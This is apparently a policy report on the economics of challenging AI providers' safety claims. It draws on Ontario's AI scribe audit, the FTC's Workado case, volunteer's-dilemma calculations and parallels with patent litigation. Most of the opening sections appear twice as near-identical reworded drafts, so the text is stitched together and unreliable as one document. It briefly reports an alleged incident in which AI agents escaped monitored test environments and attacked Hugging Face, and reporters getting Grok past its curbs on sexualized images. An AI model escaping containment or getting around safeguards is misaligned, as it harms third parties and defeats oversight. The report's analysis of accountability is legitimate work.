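# Who pays to challenge an AI provider's safety claims when many customers would benefit

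## Safety claims about AI models and the customers who could contest them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models usually publish statements about how often a model makes mistakes, what it will refuse to do, and how the company tested it. This report calls such a statement a safety claim if it is specific enough to check. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published alongside a new family of models, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its safeguards "our most robust yet". That statement is too vague to count because it gives customers no measure or margin to test. A provider is the company that develops an AI model or product and makes claims about it. A challenge is any attempt to show that a safety claim is false or unsupported, whether by test, publication, complaint or lawsuit.

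Hospitals, employers, banks and software firms rely on AI providers' safety claims when they decide what to buy. Any of them could challenge a claim, but the challenger would spend money and staff time and might lose the provider's goodwill, while other customers might learn the result for free. Each customer therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to go first.

### From the provider to the person affected

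In hiring, an AI provider's claim about its model can affect people far removed from the provider. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes software that extracts facts from CVs and job descriptions, scores each applicant against the job and ranks the applicants into a shortlist for a human recruiter to choose from. The language model inside the software comes from another company. Suppose that company claims its model misreads at most one fact in a hundred, but on CVs it misreads one in ten.

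The provider is best placed to know whether its safety claims are true. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how the model did in internal tests, and outsiders often do not. The provider also has the least to lose in the short run from an exaggerated claim, since the claim brings in sales until somebody exposes it.

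The firm that makes the recruitment software is a downstream provider, the European Union's term for a company that builds its own AI system on a model, usually another company's. It can send the model any CV and see the answer, but it depends on documents to know what lies behind that answer. The EU's AI Act obliges model providers to give downstream providers information about the model, and Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, traces how the software maker then bases its own risk assessment and instructions for use on that information. A wrong figure from the model provider therefore ends up in the software maker's documents too. This matters a lot to the software maker, because the Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use and, as Punzi and colleagues explain, makes the downstream provider responsible for the finished system's compliance.

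The employer comes next. It is a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI model or product made by someone else. It sees the shortlist and could catch a misread CV by opening the original, but it has little reason to open the CVs that the software ranked low, which are the ones where a misreading did the damage. If the claim is false, the employer loses good candidates without noticing, and it may face discrimination complaints if the errors fall more heavily on some groups. The applicant sees a rejection, loses a chance at a job and knows only about their own case.

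Even an employer who catches an error may not know whom to blame. Neumann and Singh (2026) point out in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party in such a chain generally sees and controls only the part it manages, while the parts change one another's behaviour. The model may have misread the CV, or the recruitment software may have cut off the second page before the model saw it. The provider also lacks some of the relevant information. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that information about what happens in real use sits with deployers, and that often nobody collects it. The evidence needed to settle the matter may therefore be scattered across several companies.

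The hiring figures are invented. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a real case with a shorter chain. The Canadian province approved 20 vendors of AI scribes, programs that listen to a doctor and patient talking and write the medical note. To qualify, vendors declared that their own products met requirements such as producing comprehensive notes. In the scoring that followed, the accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of the total and a vendor's presence in Ontario for 30%. There was no minimum for accuracy, so a vendor could score zero on it and still win approval.

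The procurement agency did test the systems. It gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings and had medical professionals read the resulting notes. All 20 approved vendors' notes contained at least one type of inaccuracy. Nine of the 20 systems invented content, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. The test was small, but these errors appeared even though vendors produced the notes offline and unobserved, and could have submitted the best of several attempts.

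The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, relayed a caution that the results apply to tools in use through summer 2025, and the products have probably changed since. Doctors told Wendy Glauser, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, that the scribes are accurate when a physician reviews the notes. That may well be right, but it differs from the vendors' claim and shifts the work of checking every note to doctors. The Auditor General of Ontario found that the software did not require doctors to confirm they had reviewed the notes.

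### What would refute a claim

How hard a safety claim is to contest depends a good deal on its type, because the evidence against different types of claim is found in different places.

Claims about measured performance give a number, which a tester can check on a fair sample of the material that the claim covers. Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, advertised it as "98 percent" accurate. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising in the United States, alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. Random guessing would be about 50% accurate if half the texts were human-written. Twenty texts would have been enough to expose a gap this large, since a 98% accurate detector should make at most one mistake and a 53% accurate one about nine. Smaller exaggerations cost more to expose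 because they require larger samples. A tester needs roughly 400 texts with known authors to have a four-in-five chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that a "98 percent" tool is really 96% accurate.

The parties then tend to argue about what the figure measured. The FTC alleged that Workado's model had learned to classify only academic writing, although the company said it had also trained the model on blog posts and Wikipedia entries. A figure that is sound for student essays can be worthless to a customer who pastes in a press release.

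Claims about safeguards concern what a model refuses to do or what the provider's filters block. In January 2026, after an outcry over sexualised pictures of real people, Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it had put measures in place to stop "the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing (Bloomberg, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). Grok is xAI's chatbot, which also has a public account on the social network X. One reproducible counterexample refutes a claim that something cannot happen. If the claim is only that it has become rare, the challenger has to measure how often it happens, which takes a much larger test.

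For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters gave Grok a series of prompts, some with a warning that the person pictured did not consent, and it still produced sexualized images. According to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which covered the same test, Grok's public account on X no longer put out the same flood of pictures, but the chatbot still made them when asked. xAI's sentence about "the Grok account" might therefore hold up if read narrowly, though most people who read the announcement would not have guessed that the chatbot was a separate matter. A week after the announcement, Desmarais (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that a think tank had found nudity or sexual activity in an overwhelming majority of the user-generated Grok content it analysed.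 That finding is bad publicity for xAI but weaker evidence against its claim, which concerned real people.

Claims about process describe what the provider did before release. For example, OpenAI states in its *GPT-5.6 August Update* that it ran safety tests with the models at their lowest reasoning settings, where most use happens, and capability tests at the highest. A customer who repeated the tests and got worse results would still need records or witnesses from inside OpenAI to show that the company had run them differently than it claimed.

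The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a lawsuit of November 2026 against OpenAI, disputes the company's claims about its testing process. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models in secure, closely monitored environments, and that in July 2026 agents running on such models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI's own account is that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. No court has ruled on these allegations, but testing OpenAI's released products could not have revealed any of this. Florida is also suing OpenAI, in part over safety testing before the release of an earlier model, GPT-4o, and the telling material in that case is also internal. Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims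 from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* quotes an email to the board from the head of a safety team.

### What contesting a claim involves

The most direct way to challenge a safety claim is to test the product. The customer collects cases for which it knows the right answer, runs the product on them and counts the errors. Hospitals have done this with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The product may be cheap to use, but collecting the cases and paying experts to judge the output account for most of the expense. Testers also need the provider to consent, or at least not to act against them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that outside evaluators need both access to a model and the developer's permission. It also notes that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a safe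 harbour, a promise not to sue or cut off people who test a system in good faith.

A challenger who wants to publish a result, as academic researchers have done for legal research tools, also has to write up the method well enough to answer the provider's objections. The challenger may have signed away the right to publish in return for access. According to Kalkar and colleagues, developers usually set the terms on which outsiders evaluate their models, and sometimes limit what those outsiders may report.

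Complaining to a regulator costs little at first, because the regulator does the investigating if it takes up the case. A regulator can also act against claims that nobody has proved false. The FTC charged that Workado's 98% figure was false, misleading or unsubstantiated, and any one of these would have been enough. The FTC's final order of August 2025 bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. The order also required Workado to email eligible customers about the settlement, including those who had never tested anything.

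A lawsuit is slow and expensive, but it suits disputes about process because it can force a company to hand over documents. The company may still fail to produce them, and an ordinary customer has less power than a state government to make it comply. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

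### Who benefits from a finding

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and people who don't pay can't be kept from using it. A village fireworks display is a public good because one person's view takes nothing away from anyone else's, and nobody can stop people from looking up. If the same show were held in a roofed stadium with a ticket office, it would be a club good, which people can still share without using it up but from which the organisers can exclude non-members. Free-riding is benefiting from something others paid for without contributing to it, such as watching the village fireworks without donating to the collection.

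## Safety claims about AI models and the customers who could contest them

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models or products and make claims about them, called providers here, usually publish statements about how often a model makes mistakes, what it will refuse to do, and how they tested it. Such a statement is a safety claim if it is specific enough for someone to check. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described its safeguards as "our most robust yet" in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which it published alongside a new family of models. That statement is not a safety claim because it gives customers no measure or margin to test. A challenge is any attempt to show that a safety claim is false or unsupported, by test, publication, complaint or lawsuit.

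Hospitals, employers, banks and software firms rely on AI providers' safety claims when they decide what to buy. Any of them could challenge a claim, but the challenger has to spend money and staff time and might lose the provider's goodwill, while the other customers may learn the result for free. Each customer therefore has a reason to wait for another to go first.

### From the provider to the person affected

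In hiring, an AI provider's claim about its model can affect people well beyond its direct customers. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes software that extracts facts from CVs and job descriptions, scores each applicant against the job and ranks the applicants into a shortlist for a human recruiter to choose from. The language model inside the software comes from another company. Suppose this company claims that its model misreads at most one fact in a hundred, but on CVs it actually misreads one in ten.

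The provider is best placed to know whether its safety claims are true. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how the model did in internal tests, and outsiders often do not. The provider also has the least to lose from a false claim in the short run, since the claim can bring in sales until somebody exposes it.

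The firm that makes the recruitment software is a downstream provider, the European Union's term for a company that builds its own AI system on a model, usually another company's. It can send the model any CV and read the answer, but it depends on documents for whatever the answers don't reveal. The EU's AI Act obliges model providers to give downstream providers information about the model, and Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, describes how the software maker's own risk assessment and paperwork rest on that information. If the model provider gives a wrong figure, the error carries over into the software maker's work. This matters a great deal to the software maker because the Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use and, as Punzi and colleagues explain, makes the downstream provider responsible for the finished system's compliance.

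The employer comes next, as a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI model or product made by someone else). It sees the shortlist and could catch a misread CV by opening the original, but it has little reason to open the CVs that the software ranked low, which are where a misreading does the damage. If the claim is false, the employer loses good candidates without noticing, and it may face discrimination complaints if the errors fall more heavily on some groups. The applicant sees a rejection, loses a chance at a job and knows only about their own case.

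An employer who catches an error may not know whom to blame. The model may have misread the CV, or the recruitment software may have cut off the second page before the model saw it. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that each party in such a chain generally sees and controls only the part it manages, while the parts change one another's behaviour. The provider's information is also incomplete. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that information about everyday use sits with deployers and that often nobody collects it. The evidence needed to show who was at fault may therefore be spread across several companies.

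The hiring figures are hypothetical, but Ontario, Canada, provides a real case with a shorter chain. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how the province approved 20 vendors of AI scribes, programs that listen to a doctor and patient talking and write the medical note. To qualify, vendors declared that their own products met requirements such as producing comprehensive notes. In the scoring that followed, the accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of the total and a vendor's presence in Ontario for 30%. There was no minimum for accuracy, so a vendor could score zero on it and still be approved.

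The procurement agency tested every vendor on the same two simulated recordings and had medical professionals read the resulting notes. The notes from all 20 approved vendors contained at least one type of inaccuracy. Nine of the 20 systems invented content, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. The test was small, but the errors appeared even though vendors produced the notes offline and could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best attempt.

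The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, relayed a caution that the results apply to tools in use through summer 2025, and the products have probably changed since. Doctors told Wendy Glauser, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, that the scribes are accurate when a physician reviews the notes. That may well be right, but it differs from the vendors' claim and leaves every doctor to check every note. The Auditor General of Ontario found that doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had reviewed the notes.

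### What would refute a claim

How hard a safety claim is to contest depends a good deal on its type, because the evidence against different types of claims is found in different places.

Claims about measured performance give a number, and a different result from a fair sample of the material that the claim covers can refute it. Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, advertised it as "98 percent" accurate. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising in the United States, alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content. Random guessing would score about 50% if half the texts were human-written. Twenty texts would have been enough to expose a gap this large, because a detector that is 98% accurate should make at most one mistake in 20, while one that is 53% accurate should make about nine.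 Smaller exaggerations take larger samples to expose. If a "98 percent" tool is really 96% accurate, a tester needs roughly 400 texts of known origin to have a four-in-five chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that it falls short of the claim.

The dispute then tends to shift to what the figure measured. The FTC alleged that Workado's model was trained to classify only academic writing, although the company said it had also used blog posts and Wikipedia entries. A figure that is accurate for student essays can be useless to a customer who checks press releases.

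Claims about safeguards concern what a model refuses to do or what the provider's filters block. In January 2026, after an outcry over sexualised pictures of real people, Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it had put measures in place to stop "the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing (Bloomberg, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). Grok is xAI's chatbot, which also has a public account on the social network X. One reproducible counterexample refutes a claim that something cannot happen. If the claim is only that it has become rare, the challenger must measure how often it happens, which takes a much larger test.

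For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters gave Grok a series of prompts, and it still produced such images, even after warnings that the people pictured did not consent. The Irish Examiner's account of the same test, *Grok still produces sexualized images*, reports that Grok's public account on X no longer posted as many of these images, but the chatbot still made them when asked. xAI's sentence about "the Grok account" might therefore be true if read narrowly, but most people who read the announcement would not have guessed that the chatbot was a separate matter. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026), published a week after the announcement, describes a think tank's own check, which found that an overwhelming majority of the user-generated Grok content it analysed showed nudity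 or sexual activity. That finding is bad publicity for xAI but weaker evidence against its claim, which concerned images of real people.

Claims about process describe what the provider did before release. For instance, OpenAI states in its *GPT-5.6 August Update* that it ran its safety tests with the models at their lowest reasoning settings, where most use happens, and its capability tests at the highest. Even if a customer repeated the tests and got worse results, only records or witnesses from inside the company could show that OpenAI had run them differently from how it said.

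The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, challenges claims about the company's internal processes. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure, closely monitored environments, and that in July 2026 AI agents running on such models reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI itself has said that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. These are only allegations, but testing OpenAI's released products could not have revealed the events they describe. Florida is also suing OpenAI, in part over safety testing before the release of an earlier model, GPT-4o. The revealing material in that case is also internal, such as an email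 to the board from the head of a safety team, quoted in Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

### What contesting a claim involves

The most direct way for a customer to challenge a safety claim is to run the product on cases with known answers and count the errors, as hospital researchers have done with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The product may be cheap to use, and most of the expense lies in collecting the cases and paying experts to judge the output. Testers also need the provider to consent, or at least to refrain from acting against them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that outside evaluators need both access to a model and the developer's permission. It also notes that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for a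 safe harbour, a promise not to sue or cut off people who test a system in good faith.

A challenger who wants to publish a result, as academics have done for legal research tools, must also write up the method well enough to withstand the provider's reply, and may have given up the right to publish in return for access. According to Kalkar and colleagues, developers set the terms of access for outside evaluators and sometimes limit what the evaluators may report.

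Complaining to a regulator costs little at first, because the regulator does the investigating if it takes up the case. A regulator can also act against claims that nobody has proved false. The FTC charged that Workado's 98% figure was false, misleading or unsubstantiated, and any one of these would have been enough. The FTC's final order of August 2025 bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time. It also requires Workado to email eligible customers about the settlement, including any who had never tested the claims themselves.

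A lawsuit is slow and expensive, but it is the natural route for disputes about process because it can force a company to hand over documents. Even a state government, which has more power than an ordinary customer to obtain documents, may not get them. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

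### Who benefits from a finding

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can keep non-payers out. A village fireworks display is a public good because one villager's view takes nothing away from anyone else's, and nobody can stop people from looking up. The same show in a stadium with high walls and a ticket office would be a club good, which people can still share without using it up, but from which the organisers can exclude non-members. Free-riding is benefiting from something others paid for without contributing to it, such as watching the village display from a hill without putting money in the collection tin.

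Once a customer publishes a finding that a safety claim is false, a thousand others can act on it as easily as one, and the challenger can't charge them for it. The finding is then a public good among that provider's customers. If the challenger tells nobody, the finding is private, and the challenger can switch supplier or negotiate the price while its competitors keep using the faulty product. If it tells only the partners who split the cost, the finding is a club good.

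Published results can also be incomplete. The comments on Ontario's AI scribes came from the procurement agency's own evaluation, and the Auditor General's report made the results available to any clinic. But the breakdown of errors counts vendors without naming them. A doctor can learn that her scribe made some kind of mistake, because all 20 did, but she can't tell whether it was one of the 12 that got the drug wrong.

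A published finding also helps some customers more than others. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a result should hold only for the version and setting that the evaluators examined. An employer sorting CVs gains little from a test on medical notes. Customers can also benefit from a finding that is never published. If one customer privately reports a fault and the provider fixes the model for everyone, the other customers benefit without hearing of the fault.

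Sharing assessments would save much duplicated work. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, expect that with credible outside audits, businesses and public agencies could rely on a common assessment instead of each attempting their own. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) goes further and argues that governments should fund the infrastructure for evaluating advanced AI as a public good, much as they fund measurement standards. The economic concept of a public good explains why people underpay for something, but it doesn't settle whether taxpayers, customers or providers should make up the difference.

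Any way of challenging a safety claim should be judged by how fairly it divides the cost and by how the payment arrangement affects what people find out. Kalkar and colleagues write that because developers hold the information evaluators need, developers largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays and what the public hears. A provider that pays for a test may choose an easy question, and a customer that pays alone may keep the result private.

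## When one customer will pay for a challenge and when none will

A customer that considers only its own finances will pay for a challenge if it expects to gain more than the challenge costs. Customers as a group benefit whenever their combined gains exceed the cost, which is a much easier condition to meet. Many challenges would benefit the group but cost more than any single customer expects to gain, so they tend not to happen.

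Suppose 200 deployers use the same model to read invoices. Each would be $10,000 better off if someone showed that the provider's accuracy claim is false, because it could then add checks, negotiate a lower price or switch providers. A test thorough enough to show this costs $400,000. Together the deployers would gain $2 million, five times the cost of the test, but a deployer that paid for the whole test itself would lose $390,000.

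If all 200 deployers pay $2,000 each, each ends up $8,000 ahead. If only some pay, at least 40 must contribute, and with exactly 40, each would spend its entire $10,000 gain while the other 160 benefit without paying. A sensible deployer may well keep its $2,000, because it will see the result anyway if the others have raised the money, and $2,000 won't make up the difference if they are far short. Its contribution determines whether the test is funded only when the fund is short by about $2,000, which will be rare with 200 deployers. Pledges that bind only if enough others join would at least keep contributors from paying into a fund that fails.

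Each customer gains the $10,000 only if the claim is false and the test proves it, and beforehand they only suspect that it's false. If they think the test has a one in two chance of proving it, the expected gain drops to $5,000 each, and the test needs 80 full contributions instead of 40. If the chance is below one in five, the test costs more than the whole group can expect to gain, and leaving the claim alone is the right decision. So when nobody has contested a claim, an outsider can't easily tell whether the customers are free-riding or have correctly judged that checking wasn't worth the money.

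The cost of a challenge varies at least as much as the customer's gain from it. Almost any customer could have exposed Workado's "98 percent" claim in an afternoon. The 200 deployers' problem arises when a claim is only moderately exaggerated or takes expensive experts to check.

### When any one customer could afford it

Now suppose each customer would gain more from the test than it costs. Every customer would rather pay for the test than have no test, but would prefer that another customer paid. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) and found that no strategy is best whatever the others do. A customer does best by paying if nobody else will, and by waiting otherwise.

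The group does well if exactly one customer acts, but identical customers who don't talk to each other have no way of settling which one. The remaining solution treats them all alike. Each customer acts with the same probability *p*, at a level where acting and waiting are equally good, so that nobody has a reason to change. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, sets out the calculation. Call the gain *b*, the cost *c* and the number of customers *N*. A customer that acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. A customer that waits gets *b* if at least one of the other *N* − 1 acts. Setting the two equal gives

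*b* − *c* = *b* × [1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N*−1)]

which simplifies to (1 − *p*)^(*N*−1) = *c*/*b*. The left-hand side is the chance that all the others stay idle. Each customer therefore stays idle with probability (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1)), and the chance that all *N* of them do is

(*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)).

If the test costs half of what each customer would gain from it, the results are as follows.

| Customers | Chance that a given customer acts | Chance that nobody acts |
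|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.7% | 0.50 |

Adding customers makes it more likely that nobody acts, but that chance levels off at *c*/*b*. Acting and waiting are equally attractive only if the chance that all the *others* stay idle equals *c*/*b*, however many customers there are. In a large group, requiring one more customer to stay idle hardly lowers that chance. The price of the test therefore matters far more than the number of customers. If the test cost a twentieth of each customer's gain, 100 customers would all stay idle only about 5% of the time.

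Customers can lose much of the possible benefit even when each would gain by paying for the test alone. Suppose ten customers would each gain $800,000 from a test that costs $400,000. If exactly one of them paid, the group would gain $7.6 million after the cost of the test. Under the equal-probability solution, each customer can expect only $400,000, the same as if it had paid for the test itself, and the group can expect $4 million. The other $3.6 million is lost because sometimes nobody pays for a test and sometimes more than one customer does.

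People volunteer more readily than the formula predicts. Kopányi-Peuker put 648 participants in Amsterdam and Valencia into groups of between three and about 100 and had each person decide once whether to volunteer. If at least one person in a group volunteered, everybody in it received €10. Each volunteer paid €5 in some groups and €8 in others. In the groups of about 100, roughly a fifth volunteered, while the formula predicts fewer than one in a hundred. All 16 groups with 15 or more members had at least one volunteer, although the formula gives a group of 15 a 48% chance of having none at the lower cost and a 79% chance at the higher one. Groups of three had a volunteer less often, 67% of the time at €5 and 41% at €8.

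This result is somewhat encouraging, because a large group may contain someone who pays regardless of what others do, and one payer is enough to produce a public finding. But people give up €5 out of decency or on a whim, while a manager who wants $400,000 for a test has to justify it to a finance department. The participants also had to decide at once, whereas customers can wait to see whether someone else pays. Kopányi-Peuker describes another experiment, by Babcock and colleagues, in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to invest on everyone's behalf. Someone invested in about 84% of the groups, but in two-thirds of those it happened only in the last moments. Customers of an AI provider have no such deadline, and they continue to rely on the false claim while they wait.

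The result also depends on the assumption that a second volunteer doesn't lower the first one's cost. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) instead lets each volunteer's cost fall as more come forward. A larger group can then be more likely to act than a small one, if the cost is low enough to begin with.

### Large customers and small ones

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups tend to serve their common interests worse than small ones do. Each member of a large group gets a smaller share of the total gain, so it is less likely that any member gains enough to justify paying the full cost alone. Large groups also cost more to organise, and a member who contributes nothing is easily overlooked.

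Olson's argument that each member's share shrinks as a group grows applies to a fixed sum, such as a subsidy that an industry divides among its firms. A published finding about a safety claim is a public good, so adding customers does not change what each one gains, and it makes it more likely that one of them is big enough to pay alone. Olson's point about organising costs still holds, because getting 200 deployers to agree on who pays what is harder than getting five to agree.

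Olson also observed that when members differ in size, the large ones end up paying for the small. If one of the 200 deployers were a bank that would gain $500,000 from the exposure, it would pay the $400,000 cost and come out $100,000 ahead, while the other 199 would gain $10,000 each without paying. The bank would bear the whole cost for about a fifth of the total gain. The small deployers need not be cynical to contribute nothing, since $2,000 from any one of them would not change the outcome.

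This is probably the most common way that somebody pays, but the bank will buy the test that suits its own needs. If extending the test to handwritten invoices costs another $100,000 and is worth $20,000 to the bank and $1 million to everyone else, the bank will leave them out. Even a customer large enough to afford a test may not make it thorough. Ontario's procurement agency, buying for a whole province, was about as large a customer as AI scribes could have. It tested every approved vendor, which no clinic would have paid for, but the test was small and accuracy barely affected which vendors won approval.

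### The parallel with invalid patents

Patent law has a similar problem. A patent lets its holder stop others from using an invention or charge them royalties for it, and patent offices sometimes grant patents that they should have refused. A company that the holder sues can ask the court to find the patent invalid. Since a 1971 US Supreme Court decision, other users can rely on that finding too, even if they had already agreed to pay royalties. The company that fought the case therefore pays the legal costs of a ruling that its competitors can use for free.

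In a 2004 article, the economist Joseph Farrell and the law professor Robert Merges explained why one of several infringers has less incentive to spend on a patent fight than the patent holder does. Patent Progress' *Why Newegg is Exceptional (And Just Saved You Money!)* (2013) reproduces their example of five infringers of equal size. Each pays a fifth of the holder's royalties, so each would save only a fifth of what the holder would lose if the patent were invalidated. If the royalties total $10 million, it makes sense for the holder to spend up to $10 million defending the patent and for a lone challenger to spend up to $2 million attacking it. Because spending more improves the odds of winning, Farrell and Merges concluded that this imbalance is likely to bias outcomes as well as discourage challenges. IPBiz's *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004) quotes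 the passage.

If an AI provider with 200 equal customers lost exactly what they gained, it would have 200 times the stake of any one of them. With royalties, the loss equals the gain by definition, since the money only changes hands. With a safety claim, the two match less closely. A deployer that learns to catch a misread invoice avoids a loss without taking money from the provider, and the provider may lose future buyers who aren't among the 200. But the provider's stake would have to be only $10,000 to equal a single deployer's, so the imbalance would remain under most corrections to the numbers. It also matters after a test, because the provider can afford to commission a rebuttal and the deployer may not be able to afford a reply.

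The case that prompted Patent Progress to write was an exception. Soverain claimed that its patents covered the online shopping cart and had cases pending against more than 30 firms, including eBay and Walgreens. Victoria's Secret and Avon had fought it and lost. Newegg, an online electronics retailer, also lost at trial but won on appeal in January 2013, which spared the others the expense of fighting. Settling early would have been easier and probably cheaper, but Newegg had a policy of never negotiating with firms like Soverain, perhaps on principle or perhaps to deter future suits. A company that expects many such disputes benefits from deterring later ones as well as from winning the current one. A big buyer of AI products could perhaps benefit in the same way by testing vendors' claims, since vendors who know about the tests have a reason to be careful about what they claim.

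Parchomovsky and Stein (2013), in *Intellectual Property Defenses*, imagine a defendant who would have to spend $100,000 to prove a patent or copyright invalid. Winning is worth $30,000 to her and $2 million to society, so she doesn't fight. Even if the case were worth $150,000 to her, she would spend no more than that, possibly against an opponent with far more to lose. Defendants can also argue, more cheaply, that their own product doesn't infringe. That argument helps nobody else, and according to research that Parchomovsky and Stein cite, defendants in patent cases favour it. Similarly, a deployer can show the provider that the model fails on the deployer's own invoices and get a refund or a fix, while the accuracy claim stays on the provider's website.

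Parchomovsky and Stein would let a defendant invite other users of the patent to join the case. Those who declined would have to repay a fair share of the costs if the defendant won. A deployer that tests a model has no comparable way to make the other 199 share the cost. It is also under less pressure to bring a challenge than the patent defendant, who must respond to the lawsuit, because a deployer that doubts a claim can choose to do nothing.

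### Could a provider pay customers not to challenge?

Customers may decline to bring a challenge even if it costs them nothing, as Farrell and Shapiro (2007) show in *How Strong Are Weak Patents?*. In their model, a patent holder offers licences to several competing firms. A firm that refuses the licence and gets the patent struck down frees its rivals as well, so it gains no advantage over them. If it loses, it alone has to deal with a patent holder whose patent is now beyond doubt, while its rivals keep the terms they had. Competing firms will therefore accept higher royalties than the patent's chances of surviving in court justify.

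Competition among licensees can greatly increase the royalty on a weak patent. If a patent saves a dollar on each unit produced and has a 2% chance of surviving in court, one would expect a royalty of about two cents per unit. In a central case in Farrell and Shapiro (2005), an earlier draft of *How Strong Are Weak Patents?*, the royalty is that benchmark times the number of competing firms, so five licensees would pay about ten cents per unit. If the licensees don't compete with one another, the royalty falls back to about two cents.

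The 2005 draft also allows the patent holder to pay each licensee a lump sum up front. The holder charges the full dollar per unit for the weak patent and funds these payments from part of the proceeds. The licensees are satisfied, and their customers pay the higher prices. In a footnote, Farrell and Shapiro mention an even cheaper option for the holder, which is to promise to subsidise all the other licensees if one firm challenges the patent and loses. In theory the promise deters every challenge, so the holder never has to pay. They reasonably call this unrealistic.

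An AI provider could borrow some of this. It would only need to pay off the bank, which would clear $100,000 by testing, because the 200 small deployers weren't going to challenge it anyway. If the provider offered a discount slightly above $100,000 in exchange for a promise not to publish test results, the bank would be better off staying silent, and 199 others would remain uninformed. If there were five such banks, the provider would have to give all of them discounts, about $500,000 in total, because any one could go ahead alone. The exposure would be worth $4.45 million to the customers together. If the provider stands to lose anything close to that, the discounts are a bargain, because each one only has to match what a bank would have left after paying for the test.

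Outsiders would have trouble spotting the arrangement because large customers negotiate lower prices for many innocent reasons, and a discount for silence would look like a discount for volume. It is therefore hard to say whether any provider does this, and the argument shows only that it would be profitable.

Discounts would not deter academics, journalists or regulators, and a customer might accept a discount and still test in private. The argument about competing firms also applies to only some customers. Two makers of recruitment software compete, so if exposing a false safety claim lowers the model's price for both, much of the saving will go to the employers who buy the software. Patent Progress makes the same point about royalties, arguing that a cost that falls on a whole industry is mostly passed on to consumers. By contrast, two hospitals in different cities don't compete much,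 so each would keep its savings.

The law can also limit which promises a supplier may buy from its customers. Merges recounts in *Patents, Validity Challenges, and Private Ordering* how the US Supreme Court overturned a traditional rule in *Lear v. Adkins* in 1969 and allowed companies to challenge patents they have licensed. Part of the reasoning was that licensees have a uniquely strong incentive to do so. The ruling concerns patents, so it doesn't help a customer who has promised an AI provider not to publish its tests.

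### Reasons to act, and to keep quiet, that the sums leave out

The 200-deployer example covers only customers and only one kind of gain. A rival provider could also gain by taking customers. If exposing the claim would win it 20 of the 200 deployers, each worth $30,000 a year in profit, a $400,000 test would pay for itself within the first year. Rivals are probably the private parties most likely to fund a challenge without any organising. But a rival will test what its own product does well, and it has no reason to publicise a weakness that it shares. For instance, none of Ontario's approved scribe vendors stood to gain much from publicising errors that all their products made. Competitors may also leave each other's claims alone for fear of having their own challenged.

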